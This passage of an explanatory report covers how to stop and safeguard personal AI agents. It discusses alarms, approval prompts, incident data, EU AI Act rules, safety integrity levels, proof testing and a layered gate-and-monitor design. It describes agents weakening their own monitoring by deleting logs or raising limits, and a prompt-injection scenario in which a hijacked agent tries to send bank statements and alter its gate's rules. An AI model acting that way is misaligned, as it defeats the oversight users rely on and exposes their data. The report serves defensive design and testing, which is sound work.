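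Those limits are for trained operators whose job is to respond. One alarm every 10 minutes is 144 a day, far more than most people would tolerate from a personal agent. The user also has to notice each alarm among all the other notifications on their phone.

People can notice an alarm and still misread it. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Perez reports that the operators blamed a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. If an agent's framework sends the same "unusual activity" notice for a harmless retry and a serious fault, the user may make a similar mistake. A specific notice, such as "40 emails to people you have never written to will go out in 10 minutes," is harder to misread.

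People don't always act on a problem they recognise. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to research Perez cites. A user who has spent an hour setting up a job may be just as reluctant to stop it. A rule set beforehand could help, such as stopping the agent whenever it contacts someone unexpected and looking for the reason afterwards.

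### What people do with approval prompts

Some agents wait for the user's approval. For example, Dots ask before taking sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). The user then doesn't have to stop the agent in time, but still has to read and understand the prompt.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. The experiment described earlier is stronger evidence, because testers should have rejected the planted dangerous commands but let most of them through.

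Anthropic's autonomy study suggests that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they check fewer individual steps and intervene when something looks wrong. New users let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Relying on a person to intervene can work when a programmer is sitting at a screen, but nobody is there when a personal agent runs at night. The agent can sometimes recognise that it needs help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. But an agent that confidently misunderstands its task won't ask, so its questions can't replace the user's own checks.

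It makes sense for a personal agent to ask for approval only before actions that are costly or hard to undo. Someone who approves two payments a day is more likely to read each request than someone who also has to approve archiving every newsletter.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez studied 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm involving AI, to find out how often anyone or anything stops a harmful AI system. After excluding 187 reports in which AI was incidental to the harm, Perez found no stop in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop.

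| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a company or other private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the initial coding by separately reading every report and answering the same fixed questions. In the retained incidents, they agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements by a set procedure, and personally decided those involving autonomous systems or physical harm. Perez also checked 24 harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so agreement between the models doesn't guarantee that they were right.

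The 80% figure also doesn't show how often people fail to stop a personal agent. Many of the incidents involve deepfakes, misinformation or biased decisions. Only 120 involve systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, and two-thirds of those caused physical harm. A user who stops an agent before it does damage is unlikely to report it, so the database probably leaves out many successful stops.

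Of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, 340 had a stop available that nobody used. These are the closest parallel to the escalator. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but missing, usually for lack of legal authority. The more autonomous systems more often lacked a technical way to stop them. Of the 35 incidents in this group that involved an autonomous system, Perez classified 30 as technical gaps. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, too few to support firm conclusions about personal agents.

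### What the law requires

Perez found binding stop requirements in seven AI governance instruments. Only three of them, the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law, provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others provide for action against the service or its use, such as suspending the service or revoking a licence.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let human overseers "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations and remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to use this stop. A separate provision requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents certain risks.

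As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied Article 14 from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone this until December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Most personal agents probably fall outside Article 14, however much access they have. An AI system is generally high-risk if its intended use is on the Act's list, which includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Tidying a private inbox and booking holidays are not on the list. If a company sold the same agent for screening job applicants, Article 14 would probably apply. An employer that adapted a general-purpose agent to do this could take on the provider's duties.

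The Act's duties for users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The maker of their agent could still have duties if it sold the agent for a high-risk use. This question doesn't currently arise for Gemini Spark, because Google doesn't offer it in the EU.

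## How should the safeguards be combined and tested?

Most personal agents probably fall outside the EU's rule on stop buttons, so their makers and users largely have to decide for themselves how much protection is enough. Chemical plant operators make a similar decision about their shutdown systems. They start by estimating how often each safeguard would fail in an emergency.

### Safety integrity levels

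The international standard IEC 61508 sets out the method for safety systems that contain electronics or software in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Each job that a safety system performs is called a safety function. IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that should open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

Engineers rate a plant's rarely needed safety functions by their probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a function doesn't work when needed. If a fatal accident would happen about once in 10 years without any safety function, adding a function that fails on 1 demand in 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years.

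The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Intertek (2026), a testing company, lists two scales, because engineers rate a function that acts often or continuously by its dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Rarely used: probability of failure on demand | Often used: one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 to 10 million hours |
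| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The first scale applies to safeguards needed less than about once a year, such as an emergency stop that a user needs once in several years. The second applies to safeguards needed more often, such as a gate that checks every outgoing email.

A level applies to the whole function, from the part that detects the problem to the part that acts on it. A stop pressed on a phone works only if the app, the network, the control server and the gate all work, so their failure probabilities roughly add up. If each of the four fails once in 100 attempts, the stop fails about once in 25.

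### Why a rarely used safeguard needs testing

A crashed monitor looks the same as a working monitor with nothing to report, because both are silent. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, explains that a hidden fault becomes more likely the longer a safeguard goes unchecked. Plants therefore periodically test their safeguards for hidden faults, which is called proof testing.

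If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time, it stays hidden for half the time between tests on average. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses the resulting approximation:

```
probability of failure on demand ≈ rate of unnoticed failures × test interval ÷ 2
```

Suppose an agent's external monitor fails unnoticed once in two years on average, which is a rate of 0.5 a year. (The figure is only an illustration.)

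```
tested monthly:  0.5 × 1/12 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.02
tested yearly:   0.5 × 1 ÷ 2    = 0.25
```

The exact value for yearly tests is about 0.21. The approximation is too high because a monitor that has already failed can't fail again, which matters more when the interval between tests is long. The monitor's figure meets SIL 1, the lowest level, with monthly tests but not with yearly ones.

IEC 61511 requires plants to set their test frequency by calculation, according to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*. Tests also have to be much more frequent than real emergencies. If an agent goes wrong every month but its user tests the monitor only once a year, the user will probably discover a broken monitor during an incident rather than a test.

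Repeating a partial test more often doesn't reduce the risk from faults it can't detect. HSE gives the example of a valve that the plant can test fully only every four years, during a shutdown. With that test alone, the valve's probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which shows whether the valve sticks but not whether it closes completely, lowers this to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would lower it only to 0.014, because the faults they can't detect would remain. Pressing stop and seeing "stopped" on the screen is also a partial test, because the screen doesn't show whether the agent has stopped sending emails.

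### Two monitors with a shared weakness

A second monitor seems an obvious improvement. If both are tested monthly and fail independently, the chance that both are dead when the agent goes wrong is about 0.0006. But some faults disable both at once, and engineers call these common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give a formula that adds the two possibilities. If a shared cause is behind 10% of each monitor's failures:

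```
separate faults:  (0.5 × 1/12)² ÷ 3         ≈ 0.0006
shared fault:     0.1 × (0.5 × 1/12) ÷ 2    ≈ 0.002
```

The first line is larger than 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 because both monitors are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the monthly test. The shared cause makes the total about four times as large and moves the pair from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 2 range. A third monitor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the second line would stay the same.

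The 10% assumption is below the range estimated for oil and gas safety systems. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six installations. They suggest that shared causes account for 11–20% of hidden dangerous failures, depending on the equipment. An industry handbook had assumed 5–7%, so some earlier safety calculations were probably too optimistic.

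Nobody has published such a figure for personal agents, but the likely shared causes are easy to list:

| What the safeguards share | How one fault can disable several | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The same computer | A full disk stops the watchdog, the log and the alarm | Run the monitor on another machine |
| The same account | A locked mailbox blocks both the alerts and the renewal requests | Send alerts through an account the agent doesn't use |
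| The same model | An email that misleads the agent also misleads its reviewer | Enforce the most important limits with ordinary code |
| The same network | A router fault cuts off the heartbeats, the alerts and the stop command | Use a second connection, and leases that end without a message |
| Settings the agent can edit | One run raises a limit, lengthens a timer and deletes the log | Keep them under an account the agent can't use |

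Using a different model as the reviewer only partly solves the third problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* points out that leading models share much of their training data and that all the layers process the same plan. The user can also be a shared cause. Someone who wrongly believes that newsletters never contain invoices may build that mistake into both the gate and the monitor.

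Some shared faults are harmless. If a power cut stops both the agent and a gate that fails closed, nothing gets sent. The faults to look for are those that disable the safeguards but leave the agent able to act.

### Safeguards that the agent can change

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. An agent could do this without any hostile instruction. For example, it might delete the monitor's log when its user asks it to free disk space, or raise a rate limit that keeps interrupting its job.

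The formulas above assume that safeguards fail at times unrelated to emergencies, so they don't cover a hijacked agent that raises its spending cap and then overspends. In that case, the agent both disables the safeguard and causes the emergency. The cap could pass every monthly test and still not stop the spending.

Removing all of an agent's control over its computer isn't always practical. Sadler and colleagues, who built the fruit-fly camera, gave their agent enough access to repair the instrument unattended. They acknowledge that it could use the same access to interrupt the recording. Before anyone uses such instruments more widely, they recommend replacing broad access with a few specific maintenance commands, storing original images where the agent can't alter them, and reviewing changes to the code that produces measurements. Similarly, a personal agent could have a command to restart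 its mail reader but no way to edit the gate's settings, and it could add entries to its log but not delete them.

### A model doesn't fail like a valve

A failure rate such as "once in two years" suits parts that wear out. IEC distinguishes these random hardware failures from systematic failures, which have causes such as a wrong specification, a software error or a badly planned change. A systematic fault can recur whenever the same conditions do. In a study of 34 control-system incidents cited in IEC's overview, the main cause was the specification in 44% of cases and a change made after the system entered service in 20%.

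IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, states that the probability of systematic failures can't generally be quantified, so it requires careful specification, design and checking to address them. A low calculated probability of failure is therefore not enough to earn a safety integrity level (SIL).

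A language model's misjudgements are closer to systematic failures because they depend on what the model reads. An attacker can try many emails until one fools the reviewer, then send it to thousands of users. A reviewer that misses 2% of ordinary test cases might miss almost every copy of that email.

More frequent testing doesn't solve this either. A test that finds a crashed monitor lets someone restart it, but testing a reviewer doesn't improve its judgement. Suppose the monthly-tested monitor relies on a model that misses 17% of dangerous actions, as Claude Code's reviewer did on Anthropic's small sample of real cases. The total is then:

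```
0.02 + 0.98 × 0.17 ≈ 0.19
```

Nearly all of this comes from misjudgement, so a more reliable computer would barely change it.

Test results also apply only to conditions like those in the test. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) define reliability as consistent behaviour within a system's intended operating conditions, and want agents to fall back to a safe mode outside those conditions. Summer Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox but failed on her much larger real one. The underlying model can also change, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture* notes that developers must re-estimate each layer's probabilities whenever it does.

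The standards are only beginning to cover AI. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 sorts software into three technology classes. It covers the first class, and it covers the second with additional requirements from a specification still in preparation. For the third, it allows safety integrity levels (SILs) only for the hardware that runs the software. A general-purpose language model would probably belong to the third class. Voting on the new edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

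ISO/IEC's older technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes a more practical arrangement, in which safety functions without AI protect equipment that AI controls. Engineers can test these functions in the usual way, so they are a better basis for a personal agent's safeguards than a second model.

### One complete design

This design is for an agent that manages one person's email and calendar and can spend up to $100 a month. It uses three computers with separate accounts. The first runs the agent. The second runs the gate and holds the tokens for the mail and calendar accounts, so the agent can reach those accounts only through the gate. The third runs the monitor on a different network. A vendor could provide all three computers. The limits are examples that each user could change.

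The agent can read and archive mail, and can move up to 50 messages a day to the trash, but it can't delete anything permanently. Replies to existing contacts wait 10 minutes before they go out, with a limit of 20 a day. Mail to new addresses needs the user's approval, and no mail goes out overnight. The agent can add and move calendar events, and the gate saves a copy of the calendar every evening. For purchases, the agent has a prepaid card that the user tops up to $100 each month. It can spend up to $20 at a time and $40 a week without asking.

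| Layer | Where it runs | What triggers it | How fast it acts | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | The agent's computer | A crash, or 10 minutes without progress | Within seconds of the trigger | A restarted agent, or one with only reading tools after three restarts |
| Gate | The second computer | Every attempted side effect | Milliseconds | A refused or held action, and a log entry |
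| Monitor | The third computer | Missing heartbeats, repeated calls or unusual totals | 1 to 2 minutes | A closed gate and an alert; the agent may still be running |
| Lease | The gate | No renewal from the monitor for 10 minutes, or none from the user for a week | At expiry | An agent that can read but not change anything |
| Stop control | The user's phone and the gate | The user or a trusted second person | Seconds after the press | A gate that stays closed until the user resets it, and a list of unfinished actions |
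| Prepaid card | The card issuer | A payment above the balance | Before the payment | A declined payment; earlier purchases stand |
| Revocation | The mail and calendar providers | The user, if the gate itself has failed | At once, or up to about an hour | Data the agent has already read, and orders it has already placed |

Suppose a hostile email arrives during the night:

```
02:00:00  The agent reads a hidden instruction to send bank statements to a stranger
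02:00:20  It tries to send one; the gate holds it because the address is new
02:00:40  It tries to change the rule about new addresses; the gate refuses
02:01:30  The monitor notices the attempted change and closes the gate
02:01:31  The monitor sends an alert in fixed wording to the user's phone
07:00:00  The user reads the alert and discards the held email
```

No statement left the mailbox, even though the user was asleep and the model followed the attacker's instruction. If the monitor's message had not reached the gate, the hold would still have stopped the email, and the lease would have ended within 10 minutes.

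Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* says a layer of protection should be independent of the other layers, dependable, and designed to be easy to check. The prepaid card does well on all three. The watchdog is useful for recovering from crashes, but it shouldn't count as protection against a hijacked agent because it runs on the same computer as the agent.

The lease also makes a crashed monitor easier to notice, because the user finds out within minutes that the agent can't send anything. A monitor can still fail while it keeps renewing the lease, for example if it starts without its rules. If half of its failures are like this, the probability of failure with monthly tests is about 0.01, half the earlier figure. As with HSE's valve, almost all of the remaining risk comes from faults that the frequent check can't reveal.

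The design still allows ordinary mistakes. In one day, the agent could send 20 bad replies to people the user knows, put 50 important messages in the trash and waste $40. If a fault made the gate let everything through, the agent could do whatever the mail and calendar tokens allow, though it still couldn't spend more than the balance on the card. So the user should choose tokens that don't permit permanent deletion, if the provider offers them. The design also makes the agent less convenient to use, because its browser must stay signed out of the user's accounts to keep the agent from bypassing the gate.

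### A test schedule

Some tests need a person, but software can run most of them by deliberately causing faults, a method called fault injection. The tests should use a separate mailbox and harmless messages.

| Test | What to do | How often | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop drill | Have the agent send numbered emails to a test address, then press stop on the phone | Monthly | No email leaves after the gate closes, and the next scheduled wake-up starts no run |
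| Cut network | Disconnect the agent, the monitor and the phone, one at a time | Monthly | Losing the agent or the monitor ends its authority within 10 minutes; losing the phone leaves a second way to stop |
| Killed monitor | Kill its process; on another day, start it without its rules | Weekly | The lease runs out in both cases, and the user gets an alert |
| Expired token | Let a token expire in the middle of a job | Monthly | The agent reports the job as unfinished and doesn't use another credential |
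| Planted loop | Ask for a message that doesn't exist; separately, repeat one reminder in every run | Weekly | The monitor stops both, although the second loop spans several runs |
| Attempted edit | Use the agent's account to try to change each limit, timer and log | Weekly | Every attempt fails and causes an alert |

The tester should check for results where the actions take effect, such as in the test address's inbox. The stop drill should sometimes begin with an unannounced alert to measure the user's response time as well.

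Some safeguards are hard to test. HSE notes that plants can't test some components while the process is running, and can't test others without destroying them. Testing revocation on the agent's real tokens is a milder case, because the agent only stops working until the user grants access again. An annual test, perhaps before a holiday, would at least show the user where the setting is.

Someone should repeat all the tests after any change to the model, the framework or the gate's rules. After each test, they should also check that every safeguard is back on, because a monitor that was stopped for a test and never restarted offers no protection.

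These drills are useful mainly because they find faults while nothing is at stake. Passing them doesn't prove that a stop almost never fails. Even after a user passes 12 monthly drills in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Guaranteed stopping times

A vendor could go further and promise how quickly its agent will stop. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), who work at IBM, propose such guarantees in *AGENTSAFE* as part of a wider framework for governing agents. The framework responds to a problem by first slowing the agent's tool calls, then pausing the agent, cutting it off from sensitive resources and finally killing it. Each guarantee would state the longest time the agent may take to halt, the probability that the intervention works, and the conditions for recovery. In their example, a hospital's agent that tries to read a patient's record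 without consent must halt within 200 milliseconds, with at least 99.9% reliability.

The proposal would turn "you can stop it at any time" into a promise that outsiders can check. But its figures are only illustrative, and the paper reports no measurements, only a plan to test the framework on 50 to 100 scenarios. Even if an agent passed 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could be about 3%, or 30 times the 0.1% that the guarantee allows. Showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, and even those would be little evidence of how the agent would handle an attack unlike any of them.

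An agent that halts within the 200 milliseconds may already have read a database record, because a read can take much less time than that. A gate that checks the request first prevents the read. A monitor that relies on a language model would usually be too slow to meet the deadline. Time limits are therefore most useful for harm that the gate's rules don't cover, when a monitor or a person has to step in.

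A guarantee for a personal agent should state when the clock starts and what counts as stopped. For the design above, the vendor might promise that the gate will release no new action more than 2 seconds after receiving a stop command, that within 10 seconds the user will get a list of actions that may still take effect, and that no run will start until the user resets the stop. The vendor would also publish how many drills it had run, on which version, and how many had failed. The guarantee should also cover stop commands that never arrive. In this design, losing a command from the monitor delays the stop by up to 10 minutes, because the monitor then stops renewing the lease. Losing a command from the user's phone could delay the stop by up to a week if the monitor sees nothing wrong, so the user needs a second way to reach the gate.
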